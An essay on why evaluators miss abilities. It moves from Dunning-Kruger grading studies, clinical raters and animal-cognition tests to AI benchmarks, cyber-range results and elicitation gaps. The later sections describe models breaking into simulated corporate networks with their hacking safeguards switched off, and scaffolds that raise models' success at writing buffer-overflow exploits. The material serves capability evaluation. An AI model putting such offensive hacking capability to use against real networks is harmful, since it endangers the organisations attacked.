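The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans challenge Socrates more directly by denying that people must be able to practise a craft to understand it. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), they distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about it as practitioners do. People acquire interactional expertise by talking with practitioners over a long period. Collins had done this himself with physicists who search for gravitational waves, though he did none of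 their physics. He and Evans think many managers of scientific projects rely on this kind of understanding.

Researchers have tested whether people can pass as members of a group they don't belong to, using an imitation game adapted from Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A judge from the group sends written questions to two hidden people, one a real member and one a pretender, and tries to work out which is which. Colour-blind people have heard others talk about colour all their lives, and they could usually pass as people with normal colour vision. People with normal vision have heard much less about colour blindness, and colour-blind judges usually caught them. Judges with perfect pitch likewise tended to catch people who lacked it.

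In a separate test, Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same questions about gravitational-wave physics, and nine physicists in the field read the answers. Seven couldn't tell which answers were Collins's, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

This is good evidence that someone can learn the language of a practice without learning the practice. It is only indirect evidence about judging, since Collins was answering questions and not assessing anyone. The result also shows that experts can fail to detect a lack of skill when they have only written answers to go on, since none of the nine specialists identified the man who couldn't do the physics. Collins and Evans hold that people, including those with interactional expertise, can reliably assess those who know less than they do, but tend to overrate their own judgement when they assess those who know more.

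### Grading other people's tests

Kruger and Dunning tested the claim directly. Four to six weeks after their grammar test, they invited back the 17 students in the lowest quarter and the 19 in the highest, and all of them came. Each student received five classmates' completed tests and estimated how many of the 20 questions each classmate had answered correctly. The five tests had the same average and spread of scores as the whole class, and the researchers told the students so.

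The correlation between each grader's marks and the true scores averaged 0.66 for the high scorers and 0.37 for the low scorers. Over the five tests, the high scorers' errors added up to 9.2 marks (about 1.8 per test) and the low scorers' to 17.4 (about 3.5 per test). The low scorers could tell good tests from bad ones to some extent, but not nearly as well as the high scorers could.

The statistical objections to the Dunning–Kruger effect are weaker here, because the graders were estimating other people's scores and not their own. However, Kruger and Dunning added up the sizes of the errors without reporting whether the marks were too high or too low, so the low scorers may have been harsh, generous or erratic.

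The students also rated themselves again after the grading. Dunning gives the averages, in percentiles:

| Students | What they rated | Before grading | After grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | Grammar ability | 71.6 | 77.2 |
| Top quarter | Test performance | 69.5 | 79.7 |
| Bottom quarter | Grammar ability | 66.8 | 63.2 |
| Bottom quarter | Test performance | 60.5 | 65.4 |

On the test, the top quarter of students actually ranked at the 89th percentile and the bottom quarter at the 10th. After seeing their classmates' work, the top students corrected about half of the error in their ratings. The change in the bottom students' ratings was too small to distinguish from chance, so seeing better work apparently didn't teach them that it was better than their own.

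Hodges, Regehr and Martin (2001), in *Difficulties in Recognizing One's Own Incompetence*, repeated this part of the study with junior doctors. Each doctor interviewed a parent who might have been abusing her child and rated the interview. The doctors then watched and rated four videos of other people's interviews before rating their own again. The researchers divided the doctors into thirds based on experts' ratings. The best third rated themselves more accurately the second time. Some of the weakest third did too, but less consistently, and two of the eight overrated themselves even more. Dunning's later claim that the weakest "adjust not a whit" is too strong.

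The pattern appeared only after the researchers corrected for how each doctor used the rating scale. They subtracted the doctor's average rating of the four videos from her self-rating, then divided by the spread of her video ratings. Suppose one doctor gives herself 7 and the videos 4, 5, 5 and 6, while another gives herself 8 and the videos 7, 8, 8 and 9. The first has the lower self-rating but rates herself higher relative to others. The correction is sensible, but it makes every result depend on each doctor's ratings of only four videos. The study also doesn't show whether the weaker doctors misjudged the people in the videos, because its results concern the doctors' self-ratings.

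### Missing the best performers

Dunning's claim that people fail to recognise genius in others is also a main conclusion of *On Identifying Human Capital* (Dunning, 2015), his review of research on flawed evaluators. He described an experiment behind the claim in *Q&A*, an interview for the online business magazine SmartPlanet.

Participants first took a test of logical reasoning. They looked at tests that other students had completed, which ranged from terrible to perfect, and estimated how many answers each student had got right. They judged the poor performers accurately, including someone with about four right out of 20. But they thought a student with a perfect score had only 12 or 13 right. Offering them up to $50 for correct estimates made no difference. Dunning's explanation is that when people's answers differ from a perfect scorer's, they assume the perfect scorer is wrong.

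A simple model makes this explanation precise. Suppose a grader marks an answer right whenever it matches the one the grader would have given. Let *g* be the share of questions the grader would get right, *t* the share the test-taker got right, and *k* the number of options per question. If people who get a question wrong choose among the wrong options at random, the share of answers that the grader marks right is, on average,

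gt + (1 − g)(1 − t)/(k − 1)

The first term covers the questions that both people got right, and the second covers those where both chose the same wrong option.

For a perfect test, *t* is 1 and the formula reduces to *g*, so the grader gives a perfect scorer the grader's own score. The students who took the logic test in 1999 averaged 12.9 out of 20, so graders like them would give a perfect scorer about 13, close to what Dunning reports. For a test-taker who guesses every answer, *t* is 1/*k* and the formula reduces to 1/*k*, however good the grader is. With five options per question, that is 4 out of 20, which also matches his description. The match could be partly luck, since the interview does not include the number of options or the participants' own scores.

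In this model, ignorant graders systematically miss ability. A grader who would get 13 questions right rejects seven of a perfect scorer's answers, and there are no wrong answers to accept by mistake. Random errors could also lower a perfect scorer's mark, because it can't go any higher. But they would raise very low scorers' marks for the same reason, and Dunning says that people judged those correctly. The accurate marks for very low scorers are therefore more informative about which explanation is right than the low marks for perfect scorers.

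The model fits the grammar study less well. The low scorers in that study averaged 9.2 out of 20 on a test with five options per question. If they had marked classmates' answers by whether they matched their own, they would have given the average classmate about 7, when the true average was 13.3. Their marks would have been at least 6 too low on average, but they were actually off by an average of about 3.5, counting errors in both directions. They must have given credit for many answers they had not chosen themselves, perhaps because they recognised a good answer or doubted their own. They may also have adjusted their marks towards what they thought was the class average.

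People also often give the same wrong answer, contrary to the model's assumption. Two students who apply the same mistaken rule to the Wason task, for example, would give each other full marks and reject correct answers. In his 2015 review, Dunning warns that an organisation may go wrong if it relies on the wisdom of crowds when too few people can identify the best idea. Averaging opinions cancels errors that point in different directions, but not an error that most people share.

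### Doctors who rate other doctors

In medical training, less skilled judges seem to give more generous ratings. *What Drives Faculty Ratings of Residents' Clinical Skills?* (Kogan, Hess and colleagues, 2010) measured the clinical skills of 44 senior doctors by having each of them see eight actors playing patients. The doctors then watched four videos of scripted consultations by residents (doctors in specialist training) and rated the residents on a short standard form.

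Doctors who were better at taking a patient's history gave lower ratings for interviewing (a correlation of −0.55) and organisation (−0.35). Those who scored higher for how they conducted the consultation were also stricter, with correlations of about −0.4 for interviewing, physical examination and organisation. Experience made no difference. Kogan, Conforti and colleagues (2010) wrote in a conference report on the research that they had expected the more skilled doctors to be stricter, so they are less likely to have picked a chance result out of many correlations.

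However, it is not clear which doctors were right, because Kogan and colleagues compared the ratings with the raters' own skills, not with a correct set of ratings. The skilled doctors may have been too harsh. They may also have ranked the residents in the same order as their colleagues did and only applied a stricter standard.

One possible reason for the difference is that some doctors compare a resident with how they themselves would have handled the patient. Kogan, Conforti and colleagues found doctors doing this in *Opening the black box of clinical skills assessment via observation*, a study of how 44 doctors arrived at their ratings. A doctor who always asks patients what medicines they take is probably more likely than one who never asks to notice when a resident forgets.

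Dunning describes a study in which nursing students watched videos of themselves dressing a wound and looked for mistakes that could have contaminated it. They found about three on average, while their instructors found more than six. The gap varied widely by type of error. The students noticed 92% of the glove errors their instructors saw, but only 15% of the swab errors. Since they were judging themselves, pride may have affected the results, but it would not explain why they noticed glove errors so much more often than swab errors.

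Different ways of marking may explain why graders of logic tests underrate the best performers while less skilled doctors are lenient. Someone grading a logic test can compare each answer with their own and give credit when the two match, so a grader who got a question wrong would mark down a correct answer. Someone watching a consultation may instead assume that it is going well until they notice a fault, so a less skilled doctor would miss more faults and give a higher mark. This is a conjecture, since none of these researchers had the same judges mark the same work both ways.

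Dunning's recent work on scientific headlines fits the conjecture. He described it in a talk, *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Patton and Dunning, 2026). One group of people judged whether statements such as "Pure alcohol contains more calories than fat" were true, while another group judged the reverse of each. If 70% of people accept a statement, about 30% should accept its reverse, so acceptance should average 50% across the two versions. It was usually well above that. People who knew more about science were somewhat better at recognising true statements, but their main advantage was in rejecting false ones.

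In these experiments, ignorance led mainly to false alarms. Unlike people who had just taken a logic test, many of the participants probably had no answer of their own to compare with the headline. In an interview with Powell (*David Dunning*), Dunning suggested a social reason for the leaning toward belief, which is that people learn to assume that what others tell them is true. If so, the leaning might be weaker when people mark an anonymous answer sheet, because nobody is asking them to believe it.

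Supervisors in ordinary clinical training can give the best students high ratings and still fail to distinguish them from weaker ones. *The influence of students' prior clinical skills and context characteristics* compared medical students' results in a standardised practical exam with the ratings they later received at work. Students who had done well in the exam received almost the same ratings as those who had done badly, and the ratings were inflated for both groups. The supervisor's position predicted the rating better than the student's exam result did.

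Junior assessors gave higher ratings than senior assessors in two studies described in *The Utility of the Mini-Clinical Evaluation Exercise (Mini-CEX) in the Emergency Department*, a review of research on the same kind of rating form. The reviewers suggest that the junior assessors' own weaker skills may be the reason, but junior doctors may also be reluctant to criticise people they work beside. Kogan and colleagues, however, found no relationship between experience and strictness.

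### Causes other than ignorance

Judges may also underrate strong performers out of envy. This probably can't explain Dunning's logic experiment, in which people estimated a score from an answer sheet and could earn money for accurate estimates. Envy usually requires noticing that someone else is better, so an envious judge is more likely to deny an ability than to overlook it. Envy may matter more among colleagues competing for the same promotion.

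People who feel their work has been overlooked can also become less generous in judging others. Columbia Business School's *Pay it Forward* (2025) summarises research by Mabel Abraham, Tristan Botelho and James Carter on a website where investment professionals rated one another's recommendations. The site's staff highlighted a random selection of five-star recommendations. Professionals whose five-star recommendations were not highlighted gave their peers significantly lower ratings afterwards.

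The researchers then ran an online experiment. Participants took a short aptitude test, and the researchers told some of them that their performance was "elite", whether or not they had done well. Each participant then scored another person's test and decided whether to recommend that person for the same recognition. The percentages who recommended the other person were as follows.

| Evaluator's own performance | Evaluator received elite recognition | Evaluator did not |
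|---|---|---|
| High | 44% | 27% |
| Low | 59% | 26% |

The researchers mainly compare results within each row. High performers were less generous if they had missed out on recognition, and low performers were more generous if they had received it undeservedly. Comparing results within each column better separates the effect of skill from the effect of treatment. Among participants who had received no recognition, high and low performers recommended others at almost the same rate. Among those who had received it, low performers were more generous. These results show no sign that low performers withhold recognition because they lack skill. Low performers may still have recommended the wrong people, since the percentages do not show whether the people they recommended deserved recognition.

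The two kinds of unfair treatment seem to affect evaluators differently. In a third study, the researchers told evaluators specifically what counted as elite performance. This reduced excess generosity by 17% among low performers who had been recognised undeservedly, but had no effect on high performers who had missed out. The low performers had probably inferred the standard from their own award, so better information helped. The high performers seem to have been reacting to unfairness, and in the second study those who thought the recognition unfair were much more likely to withhold it from others.

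Skilled judges also tend to assume that what is easy for them is easy for everyone. Kruger and Dunning think this is why the top grammar students underrated their own rank until they saw their classmates' tests. In a later analysis Dunning describes, top performers overestimated their peers' average score by 26%. The lowest performers overestimated their peers too, so skill cannot be the only reason.

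This assumption could lead a skilled evaluator to expect too much of an ordinary candidate, so a good performance may look merely normal. That could explain some of the strictness among Kogan's more skilled doctors, even if they saw no more faults than their colleagues. Researchers could check by asking raters to list the faults they notice as well as give a rating. If the skilled doctors list more real faults, they are more sensitive judges, but if they list the same faults and still give lower ratings, they only have a higher threshold.

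## Choosing what to test

All the judges in the previous studies assessed existing work, such as a finished logic test or a video of a consultation, so somebody had already decided that logic or interviewing was worth testing. Evaluators who choose the tests themselves may leave an ability out. This is not a mistake if they report that they didn't look for it, but it is a mistake to conclude that there are no other abilities because the tests found none. People are more likely to draw that conclusion if the list of tests feels complete, so it matters whether that feeling is reliable.

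### Not noticing what is missing

Caputo and Dunning (2005) studied this with Boggle, a game where players look for English words in a four-by-four grid of letters. As Dunning describes in his 2011 review, each player spent three minutes on each of three grids and then rated how well they had done. On average, players thought they had missed 18 words when they had missed 154. Their estimates did not reliably correlate with the true number (correlation −0.15).

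Some grids contained many more words than others, so the researchers could also measure how much weight the missed words had in players' ratings of their own ability, where zero means no effect.

| When players rated their ability | Weight of words found | Weight of words missed |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the words they had missed | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| After seeing them | 0.59 | −0.29 |

Players counted their omissions against themselves only once they knew about them. In a follow-up experiment, they bet less money on beating another student after seeing what they had missed.

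Another of the experiments is closer to an evaluator's work. Graduate students in psychology criticised the methods of four studies in which the researchers had planted varying numbers of flaws. When the students rated their own performance, they did not account for the flaws they had missed. After the researchers pointed these out, the students lowered their ratings of their methodological skills, except for skills related to their own research. They may have been better in their own area, or they may only have assumed so.

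Boggle players have little reason to know how many words a grid usually contains, and someone who had seen the answers to a few other grids would probably have guessed a higher number. Evaluators can similarly check how many abilities were discovered only after earlier tests had ended. This gives them a rough idea of how many abilities their next list of abilities to test will miss, but not which ones.

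Ecologists estimate the number of animals they haven't seen by comparing two separate counts, and test designers could borrow the method. Suppose one player finds 20 words in a grid, another finds 24, and 12 words are on both lists. The second player found 60% of the first player's words. If that player also found 60% of all the words, the grid contains 24/0.6 = 40, and the two players together have missed eight. This assumes that the second player's chance of finding a word doesn't depend on whether the first player found it. In practice, both players are more likely to find a common word like "ink" than a rare one like "knop", so their lists overlap more than they would by chance and the estimate is too low. Two testers with the same training would have the same problem, so a second list is more useful if it comes from someone with a different background.

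People do sometimes recognise their own ignorance. Dunning argues that they overreach only where they know enough to put together a plausible answer, and he illustrates this by contrasting heart surgery with football management. He calls this a threshold condition, which is unrelated to the threshold in signal detection theory.

Surveys about things that don't exist support him. Paulhus and colleagues (2003) asked people how familiar they were with 150 topics, 30 of which the researchers had made up. People claimed some knowledge of 44% of the real topics and about 25% of the invented ones. Graeff (2003) asked about two invented products and found that people were readier to claim knowledge of Yamijitsu stereos than of Thompson drill bits. The name Yamijitsu sounds Japanese, so people could draw on what they knew about Japanese stereos, but they had no similar clue from the name Thompson.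 Whether people are offered "don't know" as an answer also matters. In a study by Bishop and colleagues (1986), 11% of people gave an opinion on an imaginary Agricultural Trade Act when they had that option, and about 36% did when they didn't.

If the same is true of evaluators, the largest gaps in their testing may not be in the most technical subjects. A team with no biologist will probably notice that it needs one before testing a model's knowledge of viruses. The team may feel less need for help with testing persuasion, since everyone has tried to persuade someone. This is an extrapolation, because none of these studies asked people to design a test.

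Engineers protect against dangers they haven't thought of by leaving a large margin. According to Dunning, architects calculate how much concrete a building needs and then use eight times as much. This works because many different dangers put a load on the same concrete. A list of tests has no equivalent margin, since giving a model eight times as many arithmetic questions won't reveal that it can answer chemistry questions.

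### Tests that suit the tester's body

Researchers have often tested animal minds in ways that later turned out to suit the testers better than the animals. Gibbons, for example, once seemed worse than other apes at pulling in food with a string. The strings lay flat on the floor, and gibbons' long, hooked hands are good for swinging from branches but bad for picking up a string from a flat surface. In 1967 the psychologist Benjamin Beck raised the strings to where gibbons could grasp them, and they solved the problem.

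Elephants had also done badly in tests of insight, meaning the sudden solution of a problem without trial and error. In the classic studies, Wolfgang Köhler's chimpanzees had used sticks and boxes to get bananas that were out of reach. Foerder, Galloway and colleagues tested three elephants at the National Zoo in Washington (*Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, 2011). They first placed fruit beyond the bars of the indoor enclosure and provided bamboo sticks. The elephants scratched themselves and hit the floor with the sticks, but never used them to reach for the fruit.

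The researchers then moved outdoors and hung branches baited with fruit overhead. They again provided sticks, but also gave Kandula, a seven-year-old male, a large plastic cube to stand on, and the two females an aluminium tub. Kandula did nothing useful with the cube for six sessions. In the seventh he rolled it under the branch, stood on it with his front feet and took the food. The next day he used it nine times to reach food or other objects. Later he fetched the cube from a passageway, though he couldn't see it when he entered the yard. When the researchers took the cube away, he used a tractor tyre instead.

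Foerder and colleagues think sticks were the wrong tool for testing elephants. A stick extends a chimpanzee's reach. An elephant, though, finds food by smelling and touching with the tip of its trunk, and it can do neither while holding a stick because the tip curls back.

The comparison is imperfect because the researchers changed the location and the position of the fruit as well as adding the cube. But the sticks were still there, and Kandula never used them to get food, which fits the explanation about the trunk. The new test may also have missed an ability in one of the two females. Neither moved the tub in 28 sessions, although people had seen one of them move objects and stand on them to reach things when she was young. She may have lost the habit or the interest.

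Kandula also surprised the researchers in a test of whether he would stack blocks. They hung fruit where he could reach it by stacking three boards or by using other objects. He rolled a large ball under the fruit and balanced on it, which nobody had seen him do before. He also stacked two blocks, but couldn't reach the fruit from them. The researchers could recognise the unexpected solution because they defined success as getting the fruit. If they had recorded only whether he reached it by stacking, they would have counted a failure.

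In the mirror test, researchers put a mark on an animal where it can see it only in a mirror. If the animal uses the mirror to touch the mark, they conclude that it recognises itself. Elephants failed the test in an early study, which used a mirror that was small for an elephant and out of reach. In 2006, researchers at the Bronx Zoo used a mirror that showed the whole animal and that the elephants could touch. According to *Legal Personhood for Animals*, the elephants appeared to recognise themselves, but only one, Happy, passed the mark test.

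Even with a larger mirror, the test still depends on the animal seeing well and caring about a mark. *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror* describes monkeys with surgical implants on their heads. Rhesus monkeys had almost always failed the mark test, but these monkeys used a mirror to inspect their implants, perhaps because an implant is more interesting than a dab of dye. An interest in marks could also help a species pass. Loth, Güntürkün and colleagues (2022), in *Through the looking glass*, list a cleaner fish among the few species reported to pass. Cleaner fish eat parasites off other fish, so they have an unusual reason to care about a spot on the skin.

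The most convincing evidence that the mark test can miss an ability comes from human children. *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test* cites research in rural Kenya in which only two of 82 children passed or paid any attention to the mark. Hardly anyone would conclude that the other 80 had no sense of self. Researchers have no independent way of knowing whether elephants and monkeys have one, so they can't be sure whether a new test has uncovered the ability or only made it easier to pass without it.

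Dale and Plotnik (2017) used a task without a mirror in *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*. Elephants stood on a mat and had to pass an experimenter a stick tied to the mat, which they could do only after stepping off. They stepped off significantly more often when they needed to than when they didn't. This test is fairer to elephants than the mirror test, but understanding that your weight is holding down a mat isn't obviously the same ability as recognising your own face.

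### Clever Hans

The best-known false alarm in animal research was Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out the answers with a hoof. A panel that included experienced animal handlers found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then showed that Hans could answer only when the horse could see someone who knew the answer. The questioner unintentionally made a slight movement when the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped.

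The questioners caused this false alarm by giving away answers they knew. A questioner who couldn't do the sum would have had no answer to give away, and Pfungst found the mistake partly by using questioners who didn't know the answer. The early investigators also missed Hans's ability to read movements too small for people to notice, which nobody had thought to test for.

Elephant handlers may have made a similar mistake. In *Visual Cues Given by Humans Are Not Sufficient for Asian Elephants*, all seven handlers said they pointed every day to show their elephants what to pick up, such as a tourist's hat. In the experiment, the elephants didn't follow visual cues to hidden food, though they could follow familiar spoken commands. The handlers may have been giving other signals along with the pointing, or finding hidden food may have been too unlike the elephants' usual work.

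### Performance and competence

Psychologists separate competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. Performance may not reflect competence, as when a student does well by cheating or badly because of panic. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky and cites the psychologist Chaz Firestone, who argued in 2020 that comparisons between humans and machines should make the same distinction.

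Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. This is close to what "capability" means here, though "ideal" is looser than "achievable". They argue that researchers almost always use the distinction between competence and performance to question whether a model that succeeds really has the ability, and tend to take failures at face value. They regard this as a sign of anthropocentric bias, holding models to human standards without good reason.

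They describe two forms of the bias. "Auxiliary oversight" is assuming that failure always means the ability is absent, when something else about the task may have caused the failure. "Mechanistic chauvinism" is assuming that a model lacks real competence if it succeeds by a different method from a human's. They think a model can add if it has learned a general method of addition, even one that no person uses, but not if it has only memorised a large table of sums.

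One of their examples of auxiliary oversight involves sentences with nested clauses. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people were better than language models at making verbs agree with distant subjects. Lampinen (2023) noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none of these. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been given.

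A dispute over letter puzzles is harder to settle. For example, if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ. Webb and colleagues (2023) found that language models matched or beat the average person on these puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) found that the models did worse with a shuffled alphabet, and concluded that models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which isn't part of analogy and which models did badly without tools.

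The reply is reasonable, but someone could excuse any failure by blaming whichever step went wrong. Millière and Rathkopf partly guard against this by requiring that the extra demand be conceptually separate from the ability and that it lower performance. Evaluators can often check the second condition by removing the demand, for instance by giving the model a tool that counts. The first condition depends on how evaluators define the ability, so two careful evaluators could agree on every result and still disagree about whether the model can reason by analogy.

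People are also tempted to compare models with an idealised human. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" to describe researchers who expect near-perfect grammar from a model while excusing people's slips. Giving people and models the same test under the same conditions would correct this. One could defend the human standard on the grounds that humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language. Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start from human abilities, but say that these should guide what researchers look for rather than determine what counts as success.

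Their complaint about one-sided scepticism seems to apply less to people who test for dangerous abilities, since overlooking one could lead to harm. In the hacking tests described below, for example, the testers warned that a model that failed every attempt might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

### What AI benchmarks leave out

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models. Many benchmarks reuse questions written for people. MMLU, released in 2020, covers 57 subjects and includes practice questions for university and professional exams. AGIEval uses college entrance and law school admission tests, among others.

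These exams only sample what a person should know. Examiners can infer more from them because abilities tend to come together in people. Someone who can answer hard questions about contract law can almost certainly notice that a letter is missing a page. A language model may have one ability without the other, and exams don't test things that every human candidate can do. The model's score may therefore exaggerate how useful it would be in a law office. The exam will also miss anything the model can do that no human candidate could, such as comparing ten thousand contracts in an afternoon.

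Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, tried to find omissions automatically. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down the activity inside a language model into thousands of features. Each feature ideally responds to one concept, and comes with a short automatically written description. The researchers ran the benchmark questions through the model and recorded how strongly each feature responded. Their score for a concept is

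coverage = total response of this feature / average total response of all features

A score of 1 means average coverage for that benchmark, and a score near 0 means that the benchmark hardly touches the concept.

They applied this method to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and ten common benchmarks. The benchmarks covered a few concepts heavily and most only a little. They found 314 concepts, about 1%, that none of the benchmarks covered, including explaining why more information is necessary and classifying something under regulations. Nine of the ten benchmarks each missed at least 30% of the concepts. Many of these omissions don't matter, because most of the model's concepts are irrelevant to any given benchmark. But some of the missing concepts were clearly relevant. AGI Eval, which is supposed to test reasoning, lacked the concept of assessing evidence thoroughly and objectively. In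 a separate analysis, compilation and computer security were among the least covered concepts in SWE-Bench, a test of repairing software whose problems come from 12 projects, none of them a compiler or a security tool.

The method measures the questions' topics more than the abilities they test. Discussion of English Premier League football was among the ten best-covered concepts, although none of the benchmarks is a football exam. To decide which omissions mattered, the researchers asked another language model what each benchmark ought to include, which reintroduced a judge's idea of the subject.

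The search still goes beyond what a benchmark's designers thought of, because the list of concepts comes from the model. Bohacek and colleagues point out that the search cannot find concepts the model doesn't represent. This is a serious limit when looking for a model's weaknesses, but less so for hidden abilities, since a model with an ability probably represents the concepts involved. The search seems more likely to miss abilities that combine many familiar concepts. For example, breaking into a computer network takes planning, programming and recovery from mistakes, and a benchmark could cover each of these without showing whether a model can combine them.

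### Tests that are too easy

Even a well-chosen test stops being informative once everyone passes it. A standard model from educational testing, the Rasch model, explains why. It gives the chance that someone answers a question correctly as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Suppose two candidates with abilities of 4 and 6 take a test of 20 questions, all with a difficulty of 0. They should get about 19.6 and 19.9 right, a gap too small to notice. If the questions have a difficulty of 5 instead, the expected scores are about 5.4 and 14.6. The first test has a ceiling, a level of ability above which all candidates get nearly the same score. Similarly, weak candidates all score near zero on a test that is far too hard.

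The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, reached such a ceiling in late 2026. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small and weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers the hardest, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

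Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy cyber range in every completed run with their safeguards against hacking switched off. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt. The range had taken five months to design, build and secure, and the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

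Succeeding in all 12 runs doesn't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds on this range. A model with a 78% success rate would succeed in every run in about one of every 20 sets of 12. The results also don't show how much harder a network the model could break into. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute described its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". The runs still distinguish the two models by speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

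Leaving out the planted route was a good choice for finding unexpected abilities. When testers plant a weakness, a model can pass by finding the attack they had in mind. In Zero Energy, the testers specified the goal and left the method open, as with Kandula and the ball, so models had to find attacks the testers hadn't prepared. The institute saw them form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

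A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the testers intended, and no security team was watching for intruders. The runs are therefore weak evidence that the models could break in from outside or avoid being caught.

Making a harder test also requires knowing what a model will find hard. Testers often go by what people find hard. The AI Security Institute measures some tasks by how long they take a human expert, but calls this an inexact guide, because AI models struggle with some quick tasks and easily complete others that people find difficult. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, includes these success rates on its FrontierCyber challenges:

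| Difficulty label | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on "hard" challenges than on "easy" ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on "hard" than on "medium". Chance may explain some of this, but the labels below "elite" seem to be a poor guide to how difficult challenges are for these models. Both models scored zero on the "elite" challenges, so those challenges couldn't show which model was better.

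Testers can also update an old test. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software weaknesses, and 39% on a version rebuilt with weaknesses from the previous three months. The new version leaves room for better models to score higher. The score may have fallen because the new weaknesses are harder to exploit, or because the model had learned about the old ones in training. In the second case, the perfect score exaggerated the model's ability and hid how it compared with other models.

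## Elicitation gaps in AI evaluations

Even a well-chosen test can miss an ability if the model takes it under the wrong conditions. Kandula couldn't get the fruit with sticks but could with a cube, and language models can be just as sensitive to how testers set up a task. An elicitation gap is the difference between how a model performed on a test and how the same model performs when testers draw out its abilities better.

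### Prompts and room to reason

The easiest thing to change is the prompt, the text that gives the model its task. In 2022, Wei and colleagues showed that large language models solved many more reasoning problems when the prompt included worked examples with the intermediate steps written out. The models had not changed, so tests that required an immediate answer had underestimated them. Developers now train models to reason at length before answering, and testers decide how much reasoning to allow.

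More reasoning doesn't always improve a model's answers. When Anthropic tested its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 33 questions about biological weapons, the graders noticed that extra thinking often didn't seem to help. On four tests of laboratory biology, longer thinking raised the score on only one. An evaluator therefore can't assume that turning every setting up to the maximum will produce the model's best result.

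### A hacking test that rose from 5% to 100%

The most striking gap comes from CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests Meta released in 2024. One part gives a model the source code of a small program with a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets excess input overwrite memory meant for something else. The model has to write an input that exploits the flaw. GPT-4 Turbo scored 5%, and Meta concluded that language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence.

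Glazunov and Brand (2024), who look for security flaws as part of Google's Project Zero team, thought the test was unrealistically hard. The model had to give its answer in a fixed format, without writing out any reasoning. A human expert would form a guess, run the program and try again. The two researchers built Naptime, a system that lets a model do the same. The model can reason in writing, look up parts of the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger, taking up to 16 steps per attempt. The system then checks automatically whether the attempt worked.

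| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

The rise from 5% to 100% often quoted for this result compares Meta's single attempt with ten attempts in Naptime. With one attempt in each set-up, GPT-4 Turbo went from 2% to 71%, so most of the improvement came from the new set-up and the rest from the extra attempts.

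Repeated attempts with the old prompt achieved much less. Every success was partial, earning half marks for an input of roughly the right length, so Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at about 50%. An evaluator who kept adding attempts until the score stopped rising would have mistaken the prompt's limit for the model's.

The prompt's wording also affected scores. Meta's prompt didn't mention that the program had a vulnerability to exploit, and neither did Glazunov and Brand's at first. When they added a sentence telling the model to find and exploit a vulnerability, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

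Meta may still have been right that these models posed little danger. Glazunov and Brand thought the models needed substantial progress before they could help much with a security researcher's daily work, because most of that work is finding where to look in a large system. Each program in Meta's test is short and always contains a flaw. Even a perfect score would therefore not have shown that a model was a capable hacker, although the test did miss the ability it was meant to measure.

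### Does a better scaffold help?

Naptime is a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. The simplest common scaffold, ReAct, lets the model take an action, see the result and act again. More elaborate scaffolds make the model write a plan first, or have several copies of it check one another's work.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five recent models with three scaffolds. GAIA is a set of tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and reading files. One scaffold was ReAct, another made the model plan before acting, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds, but GPT-5.5's differed by only 6 points.

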